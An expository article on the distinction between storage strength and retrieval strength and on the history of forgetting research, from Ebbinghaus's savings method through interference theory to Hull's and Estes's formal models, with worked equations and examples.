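# Storage strength and retrieval strength in theories of human forgetting

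## Storage, retrieval and the ways memory is tested

Storage strength and retrieval strength are two measures of the same memory. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something, and retrieval strength is how easily the person can recall it at the moment. The American psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed the distinction in 1992, as part of a theory of why people become unable to recall things they once knew well. Earlier theories had also tried to separate two conditions that people usually call forgetting. A person who cannot recall a name may no longer have it in memory, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it.

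### Three stages, and where a memory can fail

Psychologists commonly divide memory into three stages. Encoding is taking in an experience, which includes relating it to what the person already knows. Storage is keeping it over time, and retrieval is getting it back when it is wanted. A memory trace is the lasting change that an experience leaves in the person. In *Retrieval as a Self-limiting Process*, Bjork, Bjork and Caughey (2007) describe the three stages as the formation, storage and utilization of traces, citing the psychologist Arthur Melton (1963).

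The distinction between storage and retrieval is fairly recent, although the scheme looks like common sense. Koriat (2000), in *Control Processes in Remembering*, points out that the older stimulus-response theories of learning, which rested mainly on work with animals, did not separate the two. The need to do so became pressing when psychologists extended those theories to people learning words. Unlike animals, people can say that they know something they can't yet recall, and they sometimes turn out to be right.

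A man cannot name a woman he met at a party last month. He may never have taken in her name because the music was loud, which is a failure of encoding. He may have taken it in, but the trace has since faded. Or the trace may be intact, but he has met her again at a bus stop, where nothing reminds him of the name. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, an online textbook chapter, notes that failures can occur at any of the stages. They all look the same to an onlooker, and the man himself may be unable to tell which occurred. Success is more informative than failure because producing the name without guessing requires encoding, storage and retrieval all to have worked, while failing to produce it shows only that at least one of them did not.

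The choice is also wider than "lost or mislaid". Davis, Loftus and colleagues (2007), in *Forgetting*, describe a traveller who forgets his hotel room number during his stay. Take him to the right floor and he could probably work out the door from its distance to the elevator, so the failure is one of retrieval. Now ask him for the number of a room he slept in thirty years ago. Most likely that number never got beyond a temporary store, in which case it seems wrong to say that he has forgotten it, and wrong as well to say that he is failing to retrieve it. For any lapse, on their account, an investigator should consider four possible sources:

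- total erasure of the original memory;
- partial erasure, severe enough that nothing will ever bring the memory back;
- a temporary failure of retrieval, which time or other cues might cure;
- no long-term storage in the first place.

One failed attempt at recall is compatible with all four.

### Recall, cued recall and recognition

A single failure to remember is weak evidence of forgetting, because the result depends heavily on how memory is tested. Suppose a woman studies a list of thirty words that includes "heron". In free recall, the tester asks her to report the words without help, and she leaves out "heron". In cued recall, the tester supplies a retrieval cue, which is any information present at the test that helps bring a trace to mind. Told that one of the words was a bird, she says "heron". In recognition, the tester shows her "heron" among words that were not on the list, and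 she picks it out. A tester would score "heron" as forgotten in free recall but remembered in the other two tests, even if her memory had not changed between them.

Free recall misses much of what a person has stored. Cued recall and recognition can overestimate it, because someone asked for a bird might guess "heron", and someone guessing among four words will be right a quarter of the time. Researchers usually correct for this by measuring how often people who never saw the list give the right answer.

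Memory tests do not have a fixed order of difficulty, and recognition does not conclusively show what a person has stored. Koriat describes experiments in which people recalled a studied word when given a related cue but sometimes failed to recognize the same word when it was shown to them. Cues can also make recall worse. In the late 1960s the psychologist Norman Slamecka gave people some of the words from a list as cues for the rest, expecting recall to improve. As Bjork and colleagues recount, recall of the remaining words was slightly but consistently worse. The order of testing also affects recall. When a tester works through a categorized list one category name at a time, people recall fewer members of the categories tested later.

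The same test can also give different results when it is repeated. Koriat cites a 1967 experiment by Endel Tulving, in which people studied a list of words and then tried to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half of the words on all three tests, and sometimes recalled a word on the second test that they had missed on the first. In a 1981 study by Michael Williams and James Hollan, subjects spent an hour a day trying to name the people they had graduated from high school with four to nineteen years earlier. They were still recalling new names after as much as ten hours of trying, spread over two weeks. Koriat concludes that those names must have been in storage during the first hour. That seems right, though the subjects might also have come across some classmates' names during the two weeks.

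### Relearning and the measure of savings

The oldest method in the field was designed for items that free recall, cued recall and recognition all miss. In *Memory* (1885), the book that opened the experimental study of the subject, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus wrote that a reproduction either takes place or does not. An observer who attends only to that cannot see any differences among the things a person is unable to reproduce. To get around this, Ebbinghaus had the learner learn the material again.

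He imagines someone who learns a poem by heart and then leaves it alone for half a year, until they can recall only fragments, however hard they try. Relearning the poem is faster than learning it was the first time, and faster than learning a new poem of similar kind and length would be now. So the first learning still has an effect, although recall gave almost no sign of it.

The inference depends on the comparison with a new poem. People get better at memorizing with practice, so relearning a poem quickly might show only that the learner has become more skilled. Comparison with a new poem of equal difficulty rules this out, because greater skill would speed up the learning of both poems.

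Savings is the reduction in time or trials that relearning shows against the original learning. If L is the number of trials a person first needed to reach some standard, such as one perfect recitation, and R the number needed to reach it again later, then

savings = 100 × (L − R) / L

Suppose a student needs 20 trials to learn a list and, some weeks later, 8 trials to relearn it. She has saved 12 of the 20 trials, or 60 per cent. Savings would be zero if relearning had also taken 20 trials, and 100 per cent if she had still known the list perfectly.

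Ebbinghaus measured his learning time in seconds and subtracted the time he spent reciting from the denominator when he calculated savings. He was his own only subject. In 1879 and 1880 he ran 163 double tests, most of them on eight series of 13 nonsense syllables. He learned each series until he could recite it twice without error, then relearned it to the same point after an interval. He saved 58 per cent of the original work after about twenty minutes, around half after an hour, a third after a day, a quarter after six days and a fifth after 31 days. By then the curve was so flat that he expected the effect of the original learning to vanish only after an indefinitely long time.

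Ebbinghaus tested only himself, but his forgetting curve has held up. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment and obtained a similar curve. Dros was the only subject and spent about 70 hours on it.

Psychologists nevertheless largely abandoned the measure. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, list the reasons. Subjects go on improving at the task for a long time, which is the problem of practice again. Scores are unreliable when the learner has to reach perfection, though a lower standard, such as 50 or 80 per cent correct, helps. The most serious complaint is that the scale may be uneven. If learning does not proceed at an even rate, the last few trials of a session may add much less than the first few, so savings of 60 per cent can't be taken to mean twice as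 much memory as savings of 30 per cent.

Their defence is a short piece of algebra. Assume that the strength of a memory grows in proportion to study time, at some rate v. Learning for a time L then builds a strength of vL. After a delay only a fraction f of this remains, which is vLf, and relearning for a time R has to make up the difference:

vLf + vR = vL

Cancelling v and rearranging gives (L − R)/L = f, so savings, written as a proportion, equals the fraction of the memory that is left. It doesn't depend on how fast the person learns or how long the first learning took. Scores on a recall test lack this property, because a person who learned the material better starts with a higher score, and for a wide class of forgetting curves that score falls faster at first.

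All of this depends on the assumption of even growth, which the critics doubted. Murre and Chessa test it on another of Ebbinghaus's experiments, in which he read lists a fixed number of times on one day, from none to 64, and learned them fully on the next. If growth is even, each second of study on the first day should save about a third of a second on the second, because roughly a third of what is learned survives 24 hours. Ebbinghaus took 1,270 seconds to learn lists he had not read before and 454 seconds to learn lists he had read 64 times. The straight line predicts around 400 seconds for the latter, which is slightly too low, but over the whole range it accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation, with no parameter adjusted to fit. The assumption looks sound for Ebbinghaus, but his data cannot show whether it holds for other learners or for meaningful material.

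A positive savings score is good evidence that something has lasted, provided relearning is compared with learning new material. It is a poorer guide to what has lasted, which could be the order of the whole list or only a familiarity with its syllables. A score of zero is weaker evidence of loss, since a trace might be too slight to speed up relearning measurably.

### From whether to how much

These disagreements between tests led to two pairs of terms. Tulving and Zena Pearlstone introduced "availability" and "accessibility" in 1966, with an experiment in which category names helped people recall words they could not recall unaided. Information is available if it is stored, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues present. The woman's "heron" was available throughout, inaccessible in free recall, and accessible once the tester mentioned a bird. As Koriat says, far more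 is available in memory than is accessible at any moment, and a recall test measures only what is accessible.

The terms "available" and "accessible" invite yes-or-no answers, which miss some differences between memories. A man can give his home address and the number of tonight's hotel room equally promptly. Both are available and accessible, but he will remember the address for decades and forget the room number within the week. The Bjorks' two strengths are quantities. Storage strength is how well he has learned an item, and retrieval strength is how readily it comes to him now. *Research*, an overview on the Bjork Lab website, works through the four combinations of high and low strength, mostly using addresses as examples.

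The address where someone has lived for several years is high on both strengths. She knows it well and produces it without effort.

*Retrieval Strength Vs. Storage Strength*, a guest post on the Learning Scientists website, gives the example of a hotel room number, which has high retrieval strength and low storage strength. A traveler recalls the number easily during the stay but has not learned it in a way that would help a year later. Bjork Lab gives the example of a friend's address that a person visited for the first time this afternoon and will probably be unable to recall in a few days.

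A childhood telephone number is the reverse case, with high storage strength and low retrieval strength. A woman whose parents drilled the number recited it for years as a child, but cannot recall it when asked unexpectedly as an adult. If she sees the number now, it will feel familiar, and she will relearn it much faster than she would learn a stranger's. Ebbinghaus's poem is another example. The distinction is most useful for this combination because a recall test would suggest that the number was lost from memory.

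In the last case, a student heard a remark in this morning's lecture, did not learn it well and cannot now recall it. Its storage strength and retrieval strength are both low. Davis and colleagues would say that the thirty-year-old room number, which might seem to be another example, is not in long-term memory at all. Describing storage strength as "low" does not distinguish a weakly stored item from an absent one. Availability, from the older pair of terms, does make that distinction because it refers to whether an item is in memory.

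A recall test measures retrieval strength. A person may fail to recall both a childhood phone number and a passing remark from a lecture, even though the phone number has greater storage strength. She may also recall her home address and her hotel room number equally easily, even though the address has greater storage strength. Storage strength has to be inferred from how quickly she relearns an item or how long she then remembers it, and this inference is only as good as the theory linking relearning and retention to storage strength.

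The same ambiguity arises with a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to produce new text. When a model stops giving an answer it used to give, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be stored in the model but no longer retrieved by that question.

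## Decay against interference, 1914 to 1959

Ebbinghaus had measured how quickly he forgot, but his measurements did not explain why. Most psychologists of the time thought it obvious that a memory fades unless it is refreshed. In 1914 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike made this into his law of disuse, which states that a connection between a situation and a response weakens when a person goes for some time without making it. Without practice, a memory decays, meaning that it weakens over time regardless of what else the person learns.

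If disuse alone causes forgetting, two people who leave a list alone for eight hours should forget the same amount, however they spend those hours. The rival idea, interference, was that other learning causes forgetting, and it was older than Thorndike's law. MacLeod, in *Interference theory*, traces the first experiments to John Bergström, who in 1893 timed people as they sorted packs of 80 cards into piles. Each card bore one of ten words or pictures. When he rearranged the piles and had people sort the pack again, they took considerably longer and often went back to the old positions. People who sorted a second pack with different words hardly slowed down, so tiredness was not the reason. Bergström concluded that the old associations still existed and were interfering. In 1900 the German psychologists Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker found a similar effect on memory for what people had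 learned first. People remembered pairs of nonsense syllables less well if they studied another list or described three landscape paintings before the test than if they rested.

### Forgetting during sleep

The best-known evidence against disuse began with an oddity in Ebbinghaus's curve. According to *Memory for Semantically Related and Unrelated Declarative Information*, he lost only 2.1 per cent of his material between 8.8 hours and one day after learning it, but three times as much over the next 24 hours. He noticed that he had slept through much of the first interval, but dismissed sleep as an unlikely explanation. Murre and Dros report that John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach believed the oddity was a real effect of sleep, and that this led to their 1924 experiment.

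Wixted (2004) explains in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting* that an ideal test of decay would keep the brain biologically active, so that traces could decay, while the mind learned nothing new. Sleep comes close. Two students, H and Mc, lived and slept in Jenkins and Dallenbach's laboratory and followed their normal routines by day. They studied lists of nonsense syllables at various hours of the day and night, then either slept or stayed awake. *Theories of Forgetting* (2000), a set of lecture notes, gives the delays before the tests as 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, with an immediate test for comparison. If decay were the main cause of forgetting, the students should have forgotten as much in an hour asleep as in an hour awake, but they forgot far more slowly when they slept. Jenkins and Dallenbach concluded that forgetting was less a matter of decay than of "the interference, inhibition,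 or obliteration of the old by the new".

Obliteration would remove the old memory, whereas interference might leave it intact but inaccessible. The experiment could not distinguish between them because it measured only what the students recalled.

Two subjects are very few, and the hours of learning are also a problem, since a list recalled on waking was usually learned late in the evening. Murre and Dros note that Ebbinghaus corrected some of his savings scores for time of day by as much as 13 per cent. Later experimenters have replicated the benefit of sleep many times but still disagree about its cause. Sleep might shut out new learning, help the brain consolidate recent memories, or slow the decay of memory traces. Fenn and Hambrick (2012) had people learn a list of pairs and tested them after twelve hours spent awake or partly asleep, counting separately the items they gained and lost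 over the interval. Those who slept gained more items and lost fewer, and the difference was larger for losses. This fits the idea that experience while awake causes forgetting, although slower decay during sleep would produce the same pattern.

### McGeoch's case against disuse

In 1932 the American psychologist John McGeoch complained that there were "no warmly discussed theories of forgetting", and attacked the decay theory that most of his colleagues took for granted. MacLeod believes that interference became the dominant explanation with McGeoch's paper.

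McGeoch's most quoted objection is that time does nothing by itself. To treat it as a cause, he wrote, "violates the usage of science and is logically meaningless". Wixted illustrates the point with ageing, since bodies deteriorate as the years pass but the years don't cause the damage. The objection is sound, but it refutes only a crude version of decay theory, in which time itself is the cause. A more careful theorist would say that ordinary metabolism gradually breaks down the physical trace, and that time only allows this to happen. McGeoch doubted this but could not rule it out. Time had much the same role in his own theory, since he held that disuse gives the real causes of forgetting "a chance to operate".

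His argument that forgetting depends on what people do during the interval had better support. Besides the sleep experiment, he could point to a 1920 study by Edward Robinson, which MacLeod describes. Fifteen people studied four-digit numbers for three minutes, spent three minutes on another activity, and then tried to recall the numbers. Over the course of the experiment, each person did all five activities: studying more four-digit numbers, multiplying such numbers, studying consonants, studying poetry, and reading prose. Only studying more numbers made recall considerably worse than the other activities did. Disuse cannot explain the difference, because it lasted three minutes in every condition.

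Decay could still contribute to forgetting despite Robinson's result. People may forget some of the numbers while they read prose, and either decay or milder interference could be responsible. MacLeod doubts that anyone can fully separate the two, because no experimenter can remove every potentially interfering event from a waking interval. This is one reason some psychologists later revived the idea of decay.

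McGeoch also pointed out that forgotten material sometimes comes back. In reminiscence, people recall something they missed on an earlier test without studying it again. In spontaneous recovery, a response that has died out returns after a rest. Neither should happen if a connection only weakens while it is out of use. This is a serious difficulty for Thorndike's law as he worded it, but memories that never return might still have decayed.

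The encyclopedia article *Interference and Forgetting* lists a further problem for disuse. Earlier learning can make it harder to recall something learned later, and disuse cannot explain this because the earlier learning took place before the later memory existed. The objection is good, but it owes more to later research than to McGeoch. He mentioned a 1928 study in which sleep before learning was beneficial but, as MacLeod remarks, did not follow it up.

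McGeoch replaced disuse with two other causes of forgetting. The first arises because people recall things in response to cues, and over the years they attach several responses to the same cue. When the cue appears, these responses compete, and one may block the response the person wants. The second is a change of surroundings between learning and test, which may remove the right cue even when no responses compete. In 1951 Bilodeau and Schlosberg had people learn two lists, either both in one room or each in a different, distinctive room. People recalled the first list better if they had learned the second in a different room, which supports both causes. Neither cause requires anything to vanish from memory. McGeoch was explaining forgetting as a failure to reach what was still there, which psychologists later called a failure of accessibility rather than availability.

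### Two directions of interference

Interference can work in either direction. In retroactive interference, newer learning impairs an older memory, as when a man struggles to recall a friend's maiden name because he has since learned her married name. In proactive interference, older learning impairs a newer memory, as when he struggles to recall her married name because he knew her for years by her maiden name.

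Psychologists study both with lists of word pairs. People learn to answer the first word of each pair with the second. In a second list the first words stay the same and the answers change. The usual shorthand for this design is A-B, A-C, where A is the cue that the two lists share and B and C are the two answers. *Theories of Forgetting* uses the pairs chair–dog and chair–tree. Measuring the two kinds of interference requires four groups:

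| Group | Learns first | Learns second | Answer required for "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroactive, experimental | chair–dog | chair–tree | dog |
| Retroactive, control | chair–dog | nothing | dog |
| Proactive, experimental | chair–dog | chair–tree | tree |
| Proactive, control | nothing | chair–tree | tree |

If each list has ten pairs, and the retroactive control group recalls eight of the first-list answers while the experimental group recalls five, then learning the second list has reduced recall by three answers. The same subtraction for the other two groups gives the proactive interference.

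The American psychologist Benton Underwood writes in an encyclopedia entry on forgetting that retroactive interference can reduce recall of the first list to nothing. Proactive interference is small right after the second list but grows with time, and by a day later it may be as great as retroactive interference.

A control group that learns only one list learns less overall, so it may also be less tired or less confused about which list is which. Recent experimenters therefore often give everyone two lists, with only some cues appearing in both. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* describes this design with the pairs knee–bone and knee–bend. The control pairs have cues that appear in only one list, so any difference in recall between the two kinds of pair must come from the shared cue.

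### Melton and Irwin's unlearning

In McGeoch's theory, people forget "dog" because "tree" competes with it during recall. Arthur Melton and Jean Irwin tested this in 1940 by having people learn one list, practise a second for varying numbers of trials, and then relearn the first. If competition fully explained forgetting, more practice on the second list should make people forget more of the first and mistakenly give more answers from the second. These mistakes, called intrusions, seemed to be a direct sign of competition.

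People forgot more of the first list the more they practised the second. But intrusions became less frequent when they had practised the second list a great deal, so something besides competition appeared to be causing the forgetting. Melton and Irwin first called it "Factor X" and then identified it as unlearning. Someone who has learned chair–dog and is now learning chair–tree keeps thinking of "dog". That answer is now wrong and earns no reward, so its connection with "chair" weakens. Psychologists already knew of a similar process in animals, called extinction. A rat that has learned to press a bar for food presses less and less once the food stops coming.

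People said "tree" by mistake less often, but they may have thought of it just as often, so the fall in intrusions is weaker evidence of unlearning than it seems. Someone who has practised chair–tree twenty times knows which list it belongs to and can avoid saying "tree", even though it still makes "dog" harder to think of. Underwood argued in 1945 that learners have to tell the two lists apart to answer correctly. If practice makes them better at this, intrusions would fall even without unlearning.

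A second prediction did not depend on intrusions. Competition alone should harm the two lists equally, since "dog" competes with "tree" as much as "tree" with "dog". Unlearning should harm only the first list, so adding it to competition should make retroactive interference greater than proactive interference. Melton and von Lackum found this difference in 1941 with lists of items that people learned in a fixed order, and McGeoch and Underwood found a weaker version two years later with word pairs. These results moderately support a second factor but do not identify it.

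### Asking for both answers

In 1954 George Briggs gave people the cue word at intervals while they were learning the second list, and asked for whichever answer came to mind first. They gave first-list answers less often as learning went on. As MacLeod points out, the second-list answer, "tree", might just have become stronger than the first-list answer, "dog". Because the test accepted only one answer, a person who said "tree" could still have known "dog" perfectly well.

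Jean Barnes and Underwood dealt with this in 1959 by asking for both answers. People learned a first list until they could recall it perfectly, and then studied the second list 1, 5, 10 or 20 times. At the test they saw "chair" with two blanks beside it, so anyone who could recall both "dog" and "tree" could write both. The more people had studied the second list, the more of its answers they recalled and the fewer they recalled from the first.

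Most psychologists took this as evidence for unlearning, because people failed to produce "dog" even when they did not have to choose between it and "tree". One can object that the second blank removes only the competition over which answer to give. "Tree" may still come to mind so readily that it blocks "dog", much as Slamecka's subjects recalled fewer words when he gave them others from the same list. A 1971 finding by Edwin Martin weakens this objection. If "tree" were blocking "dog", people should fail to recall "dog" mainly for the cues for which they had recalled "tree". Martin found instead that recall of one answer was independent of recall of the other.

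Although their experiment provided the best support for unlearning, Barnes and Underwood were cautious about the word. They preferred the comparison with extinction, in which an animal becomes less inclined to respond without forgetting the response. So they were not convinced that the old answer had gone from memory.

### Underwood and the earlier lists

Underwood had meanwhile changed the field's view of where interference comes from. He had been a research assistant to both Melton and McGeoch, as his former student Geoffrey Keppel relates in a memoir, and he picked up their interest in the older experiments. In many of them, students learned a list of nonsense syllables until they could recite it perfectly once, then tried to recall it a day later. Some experimenters reported that people forgot 20 per cent of the list and others nearly 80 per cent, which was puzzling because the materials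 and the students were much alike.

In 1957 Underwood compared these results with the number of lists that the subjects had already learned in the same experiment, and found that this number accounted for almost all of the variation. People who had learned few earlier lists forgot little, while people who had learned many forgot most of the last one. *The focus of attention is similar to other memory systems* explains that experimenters had missed this because they usually averaged recall over all the lists. Keppel (2001) reports in *Benton J. Underwood* that when Underwood tested people who had learned a single list, they forgot 20 to 25 per cent of it, against the usual 75 per cent. Underwood later put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent in his encyclopedia entry.

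This finding damaged the law of disuse more than anything in McGeoch's paper. Everyone had waited the same 24 hours, so decay could not explain why some forgot about four times as much as others. It also cast doubt on Ebbinghaus's steep curve. He had learned a great many lists, and the earlier ones may have caused much of his forgetting. Underwood thought that earlier experimenters had overestimated the normal rate of forgetting, perhaps threefold.

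Greenberg and Underwood tested the effect of earlier lists directly in 1950 and found that recall of a final list fell steeply as people learned more lists before it. The effect is therefore not in doubt, although comparisons between separate studies can mislead because experimenters who used many lists may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Underwood's further claim was much bolder. He suggested that proactive interference also caused most of the remaining 20 per cent. People who come to a laboratory have had years to learn things that resemble the list, but only one day to learn such things afterwards. Wixted sets out the evidence that later counted against this, some of which Underwood collected himself:

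- In 1960 Underwood and Leo Postman compared lists of three-letter words with lists of three-letter non-words. Words have many more associations from daily life, so people should have forgotten them faster. They forgot both at the same rate.
- Underwood and Bruce Ekstrand found in 1966 that proactive interference was easy to produce when people learned the earlier list in one sitting. When people spread that learning over four days, as they spread most learning outside the laboratory, there was none.
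- Sleep prevents new learning but cannot undo old learning, so it should not help much if old learning does most of the harm. Underwood admitted in 1957 that he could not explain why it did. Ekstrand reported ten years later that sleep improved memory for both of two competing lists.

Proactive interference is therefore a powerful cause of forgetting in people who learn one list after another in a laboratory, and probably a weaker one elsewhere.

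### Weakened or outcompeted

Underwood's result also makes it hard to believe that unlearning destroys anything. If learning chair–tree had erased chair–dog, "dog" could hardly interfere with "tree" a day later. Interference theorists answered that the unlearned association recovers with time, which explains why proactive interference grows, but an association that can recover was never completely lost. *Interference and Forgetting* takes this view when it contrasts human memory with computer memory, where new data overwrite the old. Information that people have replaced, like the childhood telephone number, is usually still easy to recognize and relearn.

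That leaves two possible reasons why someone can no longer give an answer they learned. Learning "tree" may have weakened the link between "chair" and "dog", or the link may be as strong as ever and "tree" may come to mind instead. If "tree" could be erased from memory, a person with an intact link would recall "dog" as well as if they had never seen the second list, while a person with a weakened link would do worse. No experimenter can do this, and researchers disagreed about the indirect evidence. Wixted credits Slamecka with showing in 1966 that people do not unlearn old associations when they acquire new ones. Postman and Underwood reviewed the same literature in 1973 and saw no reason to give up the idea of unlearning.

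The question is still open. In *Beyond Retrieval Competition*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had 78 students learn two lists of picture-verb pairs, with some pictures appearing in both lists but paired with different verbs. At the test, the students saw a picture and chose between two verbs from the same list, so the competing verb was never an option. For first-list pairs, they chose correctly 75 per cent of the time if the picture had reappeared in the second list and 81 per cent if it had not. Guessing alone would give 50 per cent, so these scores correspond to knowing about 50 and 62 per cent of the pairs. Second-list pairs showed no such loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues infer that learning the second list weakened the first, but concede that some competition may have remained, since a picture can bring the other verb to mind even when that verb is not on the screen.

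## Hull and Estes separate learning from momentary performance, 1943 to 1955

Barnes and Underwood had compared the loss of a first-list answer to extinction, which is often temporary. A rat that has stopped pressing a bar for food will press it again after a few days away in its home cage. This is the spontaneous recovery that McGeoch had cited as evidence against disuse. An online guide from the University of Texas at El Paso credits its discovery to the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. The rat received no reward for pressing during the rest and had no chance to relearn the response, so at least part of what it first learned must have survived extinction.

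Psychologists disagreed about what extinction does. Pavlov, and later the American psychologist Clark Hull, believed that an inhibitory process holds the response back. According to Bjork (2007), Edwin Guthrie argued that the animal merely learns a new response to the old stimulus. Neither view requires extinction to erase the original connection.

### Hull's habit strength and reaction potential

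Spontaneous recovery was one of several reasons for treating what an animal has learned and what it does at a given moment as separate quantities. Amplifire's *Science Behind Learning* (2024) mentions two others: learning that showed only once the experimenter introduced a reward, and learning masked by fatigue.

In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Hull distinguished habit strength, which is how well an animal has learned to make a response to a stimulus, from reaction potential, which is its tendency to make that response at a given moment. According to Bjork (1999), theorists expected to measure habit strength by resistance to extinction or forgetting, and the momentary strength of a response by its probability, rate or speed.

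Hull revised the mathematics in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* in 1949. Habit strength, H, rises towards a ceiling of 1 with the number of rewarded trials, N:

H = 1 − 10^(−kN)

The constant k sets the rate of learning. If k is 0.1, ten trials bring habit strength to 0.9, and ten more bring it only to 0.99. Reaction potential is a product, in which habit strength is one factor among five:

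reaction potential = habit strength × drive × stimulus intensity × incentive × delay of reward

Drive is a state such as hunger, and the delay factor shrinks as the reward comes later. Because the factors multiply, a low value of any one of them can suppress a well-learned response. If the last three factors all equal 1, a well-trained rat with a habit strength of 0.8 and a drive of 0.25 has a reaction potential of 0.2. So does a barely trained rat with a habit strength of 0.2 and a drive of 1. The two rats behave alike, although one has learned far more than the other. By Hull's estimate, drive peaks after about 59 hours without food and then declines. At around 100 hours it is too low to produce the response, although the rat has lost none of its habit strength.

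Reaction potential also varies randomly from moment to moment, and the animal responds only when the potential exceeds a threshold. A rat can therefore press the bar on one trial but not the next, with no learning or forgetting in between.

Hull explained extinction by assuming that each response leaves a little inhibition, which opposes further responses and fades with rest. A rat that presses a lever many times in quick succession without food builds up inhibition faster than it fades, and eventually stops. After a rest, most of the inhibition is gone and the rat presses again. Solomon (1948) describes a second kind of inhibition in Hull's theory, conditioned inhibition, which surrounding stimuli can control. It does not fade in the same way, so the theory can also explain why a response might come back at less than full strength.

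This account can explain recovery, but it depends on inhibition that nobody could observe directly. It also does little to explain ordinary forgetting, because none of Hull's eighteen postulates makes habit strength fall with time. A response that weakens during a rest would need a separate explanation.

### Estes's fluctuating stimuli

In 1955 the American psychologist William Estes proposed that one process causes both forgetting and recovery. He suggested that the situation in which an animal or person learns is never exactly the same twice. The situation has many small features, such as a draught, a smell or the learner's posture, and only some of them affect the learner at a given moment. In *Stimulus Sampling Theory*, Atkinson and Estes (1962) present a version of the model that fixes the number of features affecting the learner at any moment, which changes the 1955 formulas slightly.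 They call the features stimulus elements and warn against identifying them with receptor cells or any other simple unit of the nervous system.

The model rests on four assumptions:

1. The situation consists of a large set of elements. At any moment a fraction J of them is available, meaning that they are affecting the learner now, and the rest are temporarily unavailable.
2. Each element either has a connection to the response or has none. The probability of the response is the proportion of the available elements that have one.
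3. Training connects only the available elements to the response, and extinction disconnects only the available ones.
4. Available and unavailable elements change places at random, at a constant average rate.

Estes's "available" is therefore close to Tulving and Pearlstone's "accessible", not to their "available".

Now follow a single element. Let N be the number of available elements and N′ the number of unavailable ones, and let g be the probability that one exchange occurs in a short interval. An available element leaves with probability g/N, and an unavailable one enters with probability g/N′. If f(t) is the probability that the element is available at time t, then

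f(t + 1) = f(t)(1 − g/N) + [1 − f(t)] g/N′

The solution is

f(t) = J − [J − f(0)]a^t, where a = 1 − g(1/N + 1/N′)

The number a lies between 0 and 1 in ordinary cases, and a smaller a means faster exchange. The element's probability of being available moves towards J over time. If the element starts out available, f(0) = 1 and the probability falls as J + (1 − J)a^t. If it starts out unavailable, f(0) = 0 and the probability rises as J(1 − a^t).

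### Forgetting and recovery from the same exchange

Forgetting follows if training has connected every available element and no others. At first the learner is certain to respond. Connected elements then drift out and unconnected ones replace them. Each of the N connected elements is still available, or available again, with probability J + (1 − J)a^t. Multiplying by N gives the expected number of connected elements in play, and dividing by N turns this into the probability of a response:

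p(t) = J + (1 − J)a^t

For recovery, suppose that every element had a connection until extinction removed it from the available ones. At first the learner never responds. The N′ connected elements are all out of play, and each has a probability J(1 − a^t) of being available at time t. Their expected number is N′J(1 − a^t). Dividing by N, and using the fact that N′/N equals (1 − J)/J, gives

p(t) = (1 − J)(1 − a^t)

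If J = 0.25 and a = 0.5, a quarter of the elements are available, and the gap between the current response probability and its final value halves with each time step. After three steps, a^t is 0.125. The probability of a response is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.125, or 0.34, for forgetting and 0.75 × 0.875, or 0.66, for recovery.

| Time steps | Response after training (forgetting) | Response after extinction (recovery) |
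|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Eventually | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If there are 100 elements, 25 have a connection throughout the forgetting column and 75 throughout the recovery column. Nothing is learned or lost in either column, yet the probability of a response falls by 0.75 in the forgetting column and rises by 0.75 in the recovery column.

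Both results are special cases of one equation. If P is the proportion of all the elements that have a connection, and p(0) is the proportion among the available ones at the start, then

p(t) = P − [P − p(0)]a^t

Performance always drifts towards P, falling if the available elements were better connected than the whole set and rising if they were worse connected. P corresponds to what Estes called habit strength, and p(t) to response strength. The Bjorks later revived this distinction.

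Conversely, learning can occur without showing in performance. If a teacher trains someone a second time immediately after the first, all 25 available elements already have a connection, so the extra training adds nothing. If the teacher waits three time steps, about 16 of the available elements are new and unconnected, and the second session brings the total number of connected elements to about 41. The learner is certain to respond at the end of either schedule, but the probability of responding eventually settles at 0.25 after immediate retraining and about 0.41 after delayed retraining.

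Extinction causes some real loss in this model. Each session disconnects the elements available at the time, so the response can recover only through elements that were unavailable. A second extinction three time steps after the first would disconnect about 16 more elements, and the response would recover only to about 0.59.

Atkinson and Estes tested the model on experiments in which people studied a pair once and then took two tests without further study. If studying only made a correct answer more likely, and nothing changed between the tests, people should go from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. They went from right to wrong more often. The fluctuation model predicts this because soon after study most of the connected elements are still available, so more are likely to drift out than to drift back in. It also predicts that some people will fail the first test and succeed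 on the second, as Tulving's subjects later did with some of their words.

The results also matched the model's predictions about the interval between the two tests. Results for the interval between study and the first test were inconsistent, possibly because some items were harder than others. *Stimulus Sampling Theory* therefore supports the model fairly well, though with evidence from simple tasks. The theory later went out of fashion, but nobody had disproved it, according to *Isomorphism Between Estes’ Stimulus Fluctuation Model and a Physical-Chemical System* (2013).

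### Interference without unlearning

By the late 1960s, the theory that combined competition with unlearning had run into problems. If proactive interference came from competition with recovered first-list answers, it should have disappeared when people were asked for both answers. Several experimenters still found it, and they had trouble detecting recovery of the first list with the same kind of test.

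Mensink and Raaijmakers (1988), in *A Model for Interference and Forgetting*, explained these results by applying Estes's idea to context, the background against which someone learns. When a person studies chair–dog, memory stores an image of the pair together with some of the context elements active at the time. The link between "chair" and the image stays constant, while the link between context and the image depends on how many of the stored elements are active again at the test.

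Recall then takes two steps. The person first samples an image, and its chance of selection depends on its strength relative to all the others. If c is the strength of its link to the present context and s the strength of its link to the cue word, the probability of sampling it on one attempt is

c × s / (the sum of c × s over all images from the experiment + Z)

Z stands for interference from everything else in memory. The person must then reconstruct the answer from the image, which succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−(c + s)). This probability depends only on the image's own strength, regardless of its competitors.

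Practising chair–tree strengthens that pair's image, which increases the sum in the first formula. The person therefore samples chair–dog less often, although its image has not changed. This reproduces Barnes and Underwood's result without assuming unlearning, because a person asked for both answers can keep sampling "tree" while searching for "dog".

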